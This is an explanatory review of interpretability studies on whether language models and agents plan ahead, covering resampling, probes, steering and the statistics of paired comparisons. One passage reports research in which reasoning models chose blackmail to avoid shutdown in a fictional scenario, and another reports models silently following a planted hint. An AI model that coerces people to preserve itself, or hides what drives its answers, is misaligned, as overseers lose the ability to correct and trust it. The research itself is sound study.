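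A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 27% to 43% of answers to maths and knowledge questions, and in none of the answers about coin flips. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some intention before they speak, while language models decide what to say "on the fly".

A fork is evidence that the model had not settled on an answer, since a model committed to Robin Tunney should have been able to recover from one wrong name. But the model could still have been considering both actresses. The lack of a fork is also weak evidence about planning, because the model may always give the same answer to an easy question.

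With 30 samples per token, some apparent jumps are noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per token or sentence on 100 multiple-choice questions, using an ordinary model and a reasoning model, both with 8 billion parameters. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at only a few points. The noise shrank almost exactly as fast as expected from random sampling, so most of the small fluctuations in earlier plots probably did not reflect the model's sensitivity to particular words. But the few real forks are easy to miss. Testing every 16th token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near them.

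Looking for forks where the model is least sure of its next token works badly, though it takes less compute, because a model can be unsure how to phrase something without being unsure of the answer. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) illustrates this with a solution to a competition problem, using 16 continuations from each of 128 line breaks to estimate the chance of success. The total change in that chance was 0.44 at the ten places with the most uncertain wording, compared with 1.56 at ten places where the model's answer shifted most when it was prompted to answer immediately. Methods that track the answer also did best in all eight comparisons across four models and two sets of questions.

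### Sentences that redirect the reasoning

A single token is often too small a unit for studying a long solution. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences from a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. At every sentence, they cut the text and sampled 100 continuations.

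If the model simply writes the same sentence again in other words, the comparison reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, according to a separate model that measures similarity. They defined a sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers without it and the answers with it, which is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the equation sentence is the original and the other sentence its replacement, its importance is

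0.40 · ln(0.40 / 0.70) + 0.60 · ln(0.60 / 0.30) ≈ 0.19.

On average, sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work had more influence than sentences that contain recalled facts or calculations. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gave similar results.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its chance of success falls until the 13th sentence, where it starts converting the number to decimal. From there, it usually reaches the correct answer, 19.

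Earlier studies often interrupted a model and forced it to answer immediately. Forced answers don't show the importance of the 13th sentence, because at that point the model has chosen a better approach but not yet used it. Across all 20 solutions, forced answers made calculations look most important, even though an earlier sentence may have made those calculations almost inevitable.

These plans are written in the text, where every later token can attend to them. Resampling shows that writing "convert to decimal" affects what follows, but it doesn't show whether the model had represented the conversion, or the steps after it, before writing that sentence. The result would be the same if the model came up with the idea as it wrote.

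Removing a sentence doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may express it again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by resampling until the idea stays out of the text. The paper applies the method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing plans for the blackmail had more effect. A model's stated reason for an action may therefore have little influence on whether it takes that action.

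They also found that the replacement sentence has to be one the model might plausibly have written at that point. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had much smaller effects on the decision, apparently because the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. A researcher who writes the second branch by hand could wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

Some decisions have no clear branch point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They took solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it, removed the hint from the question, and let the model continue from different points in each solution. The more of a solution they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps,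 so a search for one decisive sentence would have failed.

### One prefix, one state

Suppose the model continues the same prefix twice and reaches 19 in one run and 20 in the other. Its activations were identical in both runs up to the end of the prefix, as they are at the fork in the grid, so it did not have a different plan in each run at that point.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) describes text generators that pass a private state from one block of output to the next. Such a generator could pick a number at random and keep it without writing it down, as a person can. An ordinary language model has no such state. It may store activations to save time, but it could recompute them from the text, so a random choice can affect later tokens only through the tokens already written.

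The prefix has to include everything the model has read or written. Some companies hide a model's reasoning from users, so two answers may begin with the same visible words but follow different hidden reasoning. The model could then have a different plan in each run, but the runs don't share a prefix.

The activations at the end of a shared prefix can contain information about the range of outcomes. If a probe decodes "58% correct" there, it has found a forecast, which could come from a comparison of two methods or from a general estimate that problems like this are fairly hard. The 58% doesn't show that the choice of next sentence affects the outcome, because the chance of success could be 58% after either sentence. To test whether the model anticipates the effect of its next sentence, researchers would need a probe that predicts the 70% and the 40% separately, using only activations from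 before that sentence.

### Predicting the spread of answers

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at each token. They used ten algebra questions and measured error with the same kind of divergence as in *Thought Anchors*. The best probe had an error of about 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for treating all answers as equally likely.

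A probe may predict the likely answer using only information in the text. To test this, Zur and colleagues gave the same text to a different model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes on its activations to predict Llama's answers. The error was 0.19. Most of the information was therefore available to any model reading the text, and only the gap between 0.11 and 0.19 suggests something specific to Llama. Gemma is also the smaller model, which might account for some of that gap.

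The test was also fairly easy, because the probes were tested on new tokens from the same texts they had trained on. *Forking Fast* later showed that the distribution changes little between forks, so a probe can do well by recognising which stretch of text a token belongs to. A harder test would use new questions. Because the probes predict the overall distribution at each token, a low error doesn't show that the model represents where each alternative would lead.

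Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer. They took the difference in average activations between 500 solutions that ended in that answer and 500 that did not. They then added this difference at every token from some point onward. In one problem, the right answer was a 3% profit, but the model wrote that it would calculate "the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well if it began before the word "loss" and hardly at all if it began after. Across the tokens of this solution, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach the right answer without steering. The average correlation over four such examples was 0.64.

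They conclude that steering works best while the model is still undecided. The data fit that conclusion, but after the fork the text contains the word "loss", which is still in the steered model's context. Steering may fail there because that word counteracts it, not because the model has committed internally to an outcome.

### When has the model settled on an answer?

Researchers later tested how early a reasoning model's final answer can be read from its activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but probes that combined activations from all the tokens so far worked well. On questions that mostly require recall, these probes predicted the final answer long before another language model could infer it from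 the text. On hard science questions, the probes and the other model were both near chance at first and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

An answer readable from the start of an easy question may just be a remembered fact. On the hard questions, where planning would be more useful, the early activations revealed little about the answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off three models' solutions after each sentence and forced an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma-4-26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after this point "epiphenomenal", meaning it has almost no effect on the answer.

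They found the jump by looking back over completed solutions, though, and an answer can look settled before it is. *VERS* (2026) treats an answer as settled once a model has given it four times in a row when interrupted and forced to answer. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, while letting the model stop reasoning and write its answer normally lowered it by only 3.9, so much of the loss came from relying on the forced answer. Still, the later reasoning corrected some mistakes, so a stable forced answer doesn't prove that the outcome is fixed.

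### Why did the model write that token?

Resampling can show that a token changes the outcome, and a probe can show that the model's activations predict the outcome, but neither shows that the model chose the token because of its effect on the outcome.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives examples where one token determined the outcome, but the model seems to have produced it largely because it is common. In one, Llama-3.2-3B began solving a problem about a birthday with "There are 4 friends", followed by a comma, and then left the host out of the count. When the researchers weakened a direction in the activations that favours common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. The paper presents only three such cases, as illustrations.

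The opposite pattern, where a model prefers tokens that lead to correct answers, would not prove planning either, because reinforcement learning could have made writing "Let me set up an equation" a habit.

A direct test would change the forecast and keep the prefix fixed. In the invented example, a researcher would need to find activations that predict 70% success after one sentence and 40% after the other, then swap the two predictions. If the model chooses by consequences, it should now prefer to try a few numbers. Zur and colleagues' steering doesn't test this, because it pushes the model towards an answer and measures only which answer the model gives. The "rabbit" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer, since suppressing a later word also changed the words leading up to it. However, it showed this only within one line of verse.

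## Does an agent's hidden state show which of two actions is better?

Luo and colleagues trained probes to compare the actions open to an agent at one step, whereas the probes on reasoning models predicted a text's overall outcome. Their agents are language models that move through a grid or choose products in WebShop. The probes usually identified the better action, including in many cases where the model then took a worse one. Luo and colleagues conclude that an agent can represent which action is better and still not use that information. The hidden states clearly contain the information, but it is less clear that the model ever computed the actions' values.

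### Scoring the possible actions

The agents are three open models, small by current standards: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In the first task, Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen so far and whether each is free or blocked. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 13% of maps and moved back and forth between the same cells in 81% of its runs. The other two models reached the goal on 55% to 58% of maps.

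Luo and colleagues score each move by the shortest remaining path to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. Their baseline is Manhattan distance, which counts the horizontal and vertical steps to the goal and ignores obstacles. In one example, the goal is three cells above the agent, which has just discovered an obstacle directly above it.

| Move | Shortest path from the new cell | Manhattan distance from the new cell |
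|---|---|---|
| Up | Blocked | 2 |
| Left | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 4 | 4 |
| Down | 6 | 4 |

The blocked move ranks higher by Manhattan distance, but moving left or right ranks higher by shortest-path length. Shortest-path length only approximates an action value, because it is the number of steps needed if the agent moves perfectly from then on, which these agents seldom do.

In WebShop, the score is the average final reward, from 0 to 1, over the 40 sampled continuations. These averages are fairly noisy. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two products' averages has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.09. Luo and colleagues kept every pair whose averages differed at all, so some products labelled "better" are probably worse.

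### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

In the grid, a linear probe predicts the scores of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In WebShop, the activations come from each product's identifier in the list of allowed clicks. That list comes after the product descriptions, so the model has already processed every candidate's description.

The table shows how often the probe and the model's own choice (its policy) were right at the same decision.

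| Task and model | Both right | Only the policy right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

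Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation. A similar mismatch appears in the chess puzzles where Leela represents a winning line but plays another move, although in that case the researchers could also trace how the winning line affected the output.

The grid probe is right in about 98% or more of states, so the "only the probe right" column nearly equals the model's error rate. Those errors can be counted as failures to use a known value only if the probe's success shows that the model knows the value.

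The WebShop figures have a different problem, which is that the model's choice seems almost unrelated to the value the probe reads. In a choice between two products, the probe and the policy agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens only about half the time. This is approximate because some states have three candidates.

How Luo and colleagues selected these states may explain much of this. They sampled 48 actions at each state and kept the state only if the model chose at least two different products, which excluded states where the model always clicked the same one. Near-random choices in the remaining states are weak evidence about how often the agent ignores a clear difference in value.

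Two other studies also find values in activations, but these are values of the current state, so they can't rank the actions available from it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a linear predictor on Qwen3-4B's activations, along with measures of the model's uncertainty, to estimate expected reward during training. The estimates correlated with the target at 0.83. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes similar information to a small set of neurons.

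### A good map may be enough

A probe could compute which move is better even if the model never did. Other linear probes correctly recovered the status of all 25 cells (free, blocked or unseen) in 72% to 80% of states, so the hidden states contain most of the information a probe needs to estimate distances.

Luo and colleagues argue that the values come from the model because the probe also works where obstacles force a detour. They trained another linear probe to predict each cell's distance to the goal, and it did much better than Manhattan distance on cells that need a detour. However, Manhattan distance ignores obstacles, so beating it shows only that the activations contain some information about how obstacles affect distance.

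A simple rule could often find the right move too. The agent sees only its neighbours, and the shortest path treats unseen cells as free, so the obstacle that matters is often right next to the agent. The prompt also lists the four neighbours separately. "Move towards the goal through a free cell" would be a stronger baseline than Manhattan distance. In the example above, this rule excludes moving up, but it doesn't show that down is worse than left or right.

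Still, a linear probe can't calculate shortest paths from a plain list of cells, because the effect of one obstacle depends on the positions of the agent, the goal and the other obstacles. The model must already have combined some of this information. Training the same kind of probe on the map itself would show how much, but Luo and colleagues report no such baseline.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, ran this control on models playing strategic games. A linear predictor given only the game's observations was close to chance at identifying the equilibrium or the opponent's type. A probe on the model's activations did much better at both, so the model had evidently done some of the computation needed to identify them.

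In the same study, Sobotka and colleagues make an argument that would also apply to Luo and colleagues' probe. An agent that chose the best response to the opponent's strategy, as decoded by the probe, would earn more than the model did in about 95% of games. They correctly point out that this holds whether or not the model uses the decoded information. However, the opponent's strategy was the one target where the predictor on raw observations came close to the probe, because counting the opponent's past moves nearly gives the answer. The 95% figure shows that the models play worse than the visible evidence allows, but it is much weaker evidence that they had worked out the opponent's strategy and then ignored it.

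Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, report a similar gap for GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world. They fitted a value to each state so that the agent's actions would lead to high-value states, and these values predicted 45.4% of its actions on test states. When they refitted the values to optimal actions instead, accuracy rose to 96.0%. They take this as a sign that the activations contain a cleaner ordering of actions than the agent's behaviour does.

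But optimal moves are easy to fit, because one set of values (the distance to the goal) explains them all. An agent that turns left on one visit and right on the next doesn't fit any single set of values. The test states also share neighbouring cells with the training states, so features that only identify each cell could account for part of the 96.0%.

### Errors that follow from a poor map

An agent may choose badly because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), using GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. They used a small neural network to decode a map from the model's activations, then calculated the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded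 map.

This partly disagrees with Luo and colleagues, who found accurate maps even when the agent made wrong moves. The results may differ because their grid had only 25 cells and their prompts listed what the agent had seen.

The 57.9% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the decoded maps often miss walls, and an agent that simply heads for the goal and bumps into walls would look sensible on them. Arghal and colleagues also report that 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, depending on the size of the grid. The model therefore has better information about the grid than the decoded map contains, and some of the map's errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

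### Natural Value Transport

If the model represents values, changing that representation should change its choice. Luo and colleagues first tried steering along the probe's direction, which had limited and inconsistent effects. They then developed Natural Value Transport (NVT), which uses how activations normally change when values change.

1. Collect matched comparisons. In the grid, these are edited pairs: two prompts that differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked. In WebShop, they are within-pass comparisons between two products in the same prompt.
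2. For comparison i, record the difference in value, Δvᵢ, and the difference in activations, Δhᵢ. In WebShop, Δvᵢ is the difference in average reward. In the grid, it has four numbers, one for each move, and these come from the probe's predictions instead of the true distances.
3. Find the matrix B that best predicts the activation differences from the value differences.
4. At a new decision, let the probe choose a preferred action, and set a target change δv that favours it. In the grid, the target raises the predicted distance after the model's own move by half a step and lowers the distance after the preferred move by half a step.
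5. Add αBδv to the activations, where α sets the strength. In WebShop, one product gets half of this change and the other gets half with the opposite sign.

Step 3 minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where wᵢ is the weight of a comparison and λ keeps B small. With a single value difference, as in WebShop, the solution is

B = Σᵢ wᵢΔvᵢΔhᵢ / (Σᵢ wᵢΔvᵢ² + λ).

The pairs with the largest gap in value therefore have the most influence on the direction.

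This direction can differ from the probe's. For example, suppose one activation equals the value plus unrelated noise, and a second activation contains only the same noise. A probe can recover the value perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the value rises by 1, only the first activation changes, so NVT finds (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second activation, which a real change in value never does. The later layers may respond poorly to this unusual combination.

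To compare the methods, Luo and colleagues measured how much the model's log-odds shifted towards the preferred action as they increased α. They gave the control vectors the same length as the NVT vector. The probe's direction worked at some layers, but without a consistent pattern across tasks. NVT worked more consistently, mostly in the later layers, and neither random nor shuffled vectors reliably reproduced that pattern.

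The shuffled control differs between the two tasks. In the grid, Luo and colleagues mismatched the value differences and activation differences before fitting B, which tests whether the pairing matters. In WebShop, they fitted B normally and then scrambled the order of its entries. The scrambled vector is unlike any natural difference between products, so it works more like a second random control. A direction fitted to mismatched products would have better tested whether value matters or whether any typical difference between two products would shift the choice.

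Even in the grid, NVT may change more than the value, because marking a cell as blocked changes the model's map as well as the distances, and B can capture both. The policy might then respond to an obstacle that the steering has in effect added to the map. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that editing the prompt may change more than value information. In WebShop, a better product usually matches the request more closely, so NVT may strengthen that match without affecting any forecast of reward.

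### Did the agents do better?

Luo and colleagues then ran the agents with NVT switched on and measured the share of maps solved in the grid and the average reward in WebShop.

| Task and model | Runs | Without steering | With steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 14% | 30% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% | 64% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 59% | 68% | 37.3% |
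| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

All six results improved, which would be unlikely if steering did nothing. Most of the individual gains are small for this number of runs. If we treat the steered and unsteered runs as independent, the gain for Qwen2.5-7B in the grid is 2.8 standard errors, but the other two grid gains are 0.9 and 1.3. In WebShop, the gain for Qwen2.5-32B is at least 2.8 standard errors, however widely the rewards vary. The steered and unsteered runs use the same maps and shopping tasks, so a paired analysis could be more precise.

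These runs have no control with random vectors, which matters because the agents often get stuck in loops and almost any disturbance might free them. For Qwen2.5-7B in the grid, the share of runs with a loop fell from 85% to 64%. Luo and colleagues also replaced moves into known obstacles with the "highest-scored valid action". If that score comes from the probe, the probe sometimes determined the move directly.

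An agent that always took the grid probe's first choice would nearly always follow the shortest known route and change course when it met an obstacle. It would probably solve many more maps than the steered agents did. Luo and colleagues did not let the probe choose the actions because they wanted to test whether the model's own choice would respond to its internal values. It did respond, but far from completely.

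*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports less encouraging results for correcting a model this way. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous cases, and the interpretability methods in the study could not correct the errors. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the second also depends on how readily the model flags a case as dangerous.

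### Would reasoning close the gap?

Luo and colleagues prompt the models to give an action with no explanation. The Qwen2.5 models have no separate thinking mode, so they have to turn any values they represent into a choice within a single pass. GPT-OSS-20B can reason first, at a low setting, but the probe uses activations from before that reasoning starts.

Reasoning greatly reduces a similar gap between judgement and action in tool use. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool with whether they call one. In the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly, the right judgement with the wrong action was more common than the reverse by 42.6 percentage points. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2.0 points. The study measures only behaviour, but it suggests that some of the gap in Luo and colleagues' agents might disappear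 if they could reason before acting.

Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. The probability it assigned to the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. At the end of the prompt, where Luo and colleagues recorded activations, this model has often not yet settled on a move.

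They also report that reasoning brings actions closer to the model's values. They define a belief-action gap as the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one, given a decoded estimate of where the agent is. This gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But they inferred the values from the agent's actions, separately before and after reasoning. The values inferred before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of actions on new states, little better than a random choice among four moves, so the 0.467 is hard to interpret.

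The written reasoning had a strong effect on the choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from a second, the model gave the second decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67. Steering the activations of the last few reasoning tokens produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another run produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer they tried. The rest of the reasoning was still in the text, so the model could presumably get its conclusion from there.

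### From a value to a plan

Other studies have looked directly for the later steps of a plan. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, to rearrange coloured blocks into a given arrangement. At the first step of a six-step plan, a linear probe on Llama-2 predicted with 51% accuracy the colour that would complete the sixth step, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours.

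Men and colleagues conclude that the models look ahead, but only over short distances. However, the prompt states the goal, and the last step usually completes part of it. In the example they print, just two blocks have another block on top in the goal, so a probe that read only the goal could narrow the last answer to two colours. They also tested each probe on only about 80 plans, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 62% for accuracy, and they reported the best accuracy they found.

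In a second experiment, they hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model and then revealed one step at a time. Revealing the second step raised the probability of the right answer at the sixth by 0.24. This shows that the model uses its earlier moves, but those moves also help it work out where the blocks are now, so the result doesn't show that the model was preparing for the sixth step when it wrote the second.

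More recent attempts to decode several of an agent's future steps have had limited success. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves at once. Using activations from after the reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Chance is 0.1%, so the activations contain some information about later moves, but far too little to recover the route. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also finds that activations during written reasoning contain limited information about the steps ahead.

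An agent can also write its plan down and refer back to it. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested how long such a plan affects the agent's activations in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. They recorded a run of Llama-3.1-70B with a written plan, replayed the same actions and observations without the plan, and compared the activations before each action. The two versions are an edited pair extended over a whole trajectory.

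The measure, one minus the cosine similarity, is zero when two sets of activations point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. This drop doesn't show that the agent had forgotten its plan, because its first response after writing the plan may repeat parts of it, and that response appears in both versions from then on. The versions also differ in length, which shifts the position of every later token. In an exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before acting, the difference instead grew over time.

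## What else differs between two trajectories besides the plan?

Mehta and Datta's two versions of each run differed in length as well as in whether the agent had written a plan, so either difference could have affected the activations. Most paired comparisons have the same problem, and the pairs often differ in several extra ways. Researchers can control for most of these differences, but each control has a drawback, usually that it leaves less data to analyze.

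### When the chosen line is also a pawn ahead

After the branch point, the two trajectories are in different states, and a probe may detect that difference rather than a plan. Suppose a researcher collects 100 pairs of chess lines, one chosen by the program and one rejected. Five moves after the branch, the player has one more pawn in the chosen line in 80 pairs, and the two lines have equal material in the other 20. A readout that only counts pawns, and guesses when the counts are equal, identifies the chosen line in all 80 unequal pairs and about 10 of the equal ones, so it scores about 90%.

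A probe that scores 92% on these pairs is therefore barely better than counting pawns. Even a real plan signal would be hard to see in the score. If a readout counted pawns in the 80% of pairs where that helped, and also identified the chosen line in 70% of the level pairs, it would score 80 + 14 = 94%.

The usual control is matching, which here means keeping only the 20 level pairs. Counting pawns then scores 50%, but the sample is so small that the 95% margin of error is

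1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percentage points either way. To rule out guessing at the 5% level, a readout needs at least 15 of the 20 pairs right. One that is really right 70% of the time would manage that only 42% of the time, so a failure on the matched pairs would mean little. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general: control tasks test whether a success is trustworthy, but statistical power determines whether a failure means anything. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 level pairs. Since only one pair in five is level, the researcher would have to collect about 1,900.

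Matching removes only differences in the features that someone chose to match. In chess, matched pairs may still differ in king safety or piece activity. Matching on more features quickly reduces the number of usable pairs. If one pair in five matches on each of four independent features, only one in 625 matches on all four.

### Using sacrifices to separate material from choice

A crossed design keeps the unequal pairs and adds the missing combination. Suppose the researcher finds 80 more pairs in which the chosen line is a pawn behind because the program sacrificed one. Counting pawns now gets 90 of the 180 pairs right, or 50%. It gets every sacrifice wrong, so a readout that does well on those pairs must use something else. With 80 sacrifices, the margin of error is about 11 points instead of 22.

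Crossing also helps when the researcher averages activation differences. If being a pawn ahead contributes u to the difference and the plan contributes v, the average over equal numbers of both kinds of pair is

½[(u + v) + (−u + v)] = v.

This works only if the two contributions are additive and the plan contributes the same amount in both groups. Sacrifices may well violate the second condition, because they often begin an attack on the king. The researcher would then have separated material from choice but introduced a new difference between the groups.

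*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a study of moral language. Both sentences in a pair contain the same morally loaded verb, so the verb can't reveal the answer. A classifier using single words scored 0.63, while a probe on the model's activations scored 0.85 on sentence constructions absent from its training data. A chess study could run a similar test by training a probe only on pairs where the chosen line is ahead, then testing it on sacrifices.

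In a network without memory, the plan can't change while the input stays the same, so no experiment can vary the plan while holding the whole state fixed. The researcher has to decide which features of the state to separate from the plan.

### When one line is simply winning

AlphaZero's search tends to choose lines with high values, so a probe that detects who is winning can usually pick out the chosen line. Schut and colleagues filtered out arbitrary choices, which makes this easier because the remaining pairs are the ones whose lines differ most clearly in value.

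Matching on value would keep mainly the pairs they dropped. A researcher could compromise by keeping pairs with small but clear gaps in value and checking how the probe's accuracy changes with the size of the gap. If accuracy falls towards 50% as the gap shrinks, the probe is probably reading value.

It may be better to use the probe to predict what happens in a line rather than which line is better. Two positions can both give an 80% chance of winning, one through an attack on the king and the other by promoting a pawn. Their values are the same, but a probe for later moves, like the one Jenner and colleagues trained, might distinguish them. Someone has to define the kinds of plan in advance, however. The probe may also be able to infer the plan from the current position alone, because an attack on the king needs pieces near the king.

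### Pairs selected for a clear result

Researchers often keep only the cases most likely to show planning. Jenner and colleagues, for example, chose hard puzzles that Leela solves. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This is a sensible way to find advanced ideas, but the findings may not apply to the many positions where both versions agree.

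Selection can also guarantee part of a result. Jenner and colleagues selected edits that made the best move much less likely. Those edits must have changed some activations that matter to the output, so patching the right ones was bound to have a large effect. The experiment could still show where those activations were, so the comparison with other squares is more informative than the size of the effect.

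To check for selection, researchers can run the same analysis on a random sample of the agent's decisions and report how each filter changes the result. The effect will probably be weaker in a random sample, and many positions will have several good continuations, so the probe will have no single right answer for them. Researchers can also study the cases a filter removed, as Sandmann and colleagues did with puzzles that Leela fails.

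### Alternatives the agent would rarely choose

A researcher often has to force an action to create the second half of a branch pair. This can put the agent in states it seldom reached during training, and its activations may reflect that unfamiliarity. For example, if an agent almost always turns left at forks, a probe can separate the two corridors by detecting how unfamiliar the right-hand one is.

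Bigelow et al. and Cruz used only alternatives that the agent often chooses, which reduces this problem but can exclude most of the data. An agent undecided between two actions may also have no settled plan for either.

A placebo pair takes less work. The researcher could build mazes in which both corridors reach the goal in six steps, then force the left-turning agent to go right. The forced route is unusual for the agent but just as good. If the probe still labels that route as the rejected line, it is probably detecting unfamiliarity or a habit of turning left.

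### Lines of different lengths

In the original grid, the left corridor takes six steps and the right one ten. After six steps, one agent is at the goal and the other has four steps left, so a comparison at step 6 matches the end of one route with the middle of the other. Cutting both recordings to the same length would leave out the end of the longer route. The researcher could instead compare states with the same number of steps remaining, but then the agents have been on their separate routes for different lengths of time.

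Another option is to reduce each trajectory to one score, but the choice of summary can determine the result. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, a study of reasoning models, reports that probes scored little better than chance (50%) when using the average over tokens or only the last token, but up to 95% when using the maximum.

Taking the maximum score also favours longer trajectories. If the probe's scores were independent noise, the highest of the 16 scores in the grid example would be equally likely to fall on any step, so it would fall on the ten-step route with probability 10/16, or 62.5%. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually correlated, so the real bias would differ, but a classifier given only the lengths would show how much length alone reveals.

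In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) controlled for position within a sequence. They copied activations from each token of a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a linear probe to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

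Copies from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position in different solutions. This kept each position's success rate but mismatched labels and solutions. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only 0.55, so position explains little of the 0.84. The same control would work for steps after a branch point, but it needs many trajectories, and few may reach the later positions.

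### What an observer could work out from the board

A chess commentator can often predict the next few moves from the board. A probe may also predict them from activations that describe the board well, even if the network never represents those moves. Three kinds of baseline are common, and they test different things.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether a probe learns a task by itself. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. In the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

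| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the activations encode.

Chess positions seldom repeat, so a control task for planning would need to attach its random labels to something that does repeat. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all activations at the same place in the sequence the same random label. Their probe scored 0.62 on this task.

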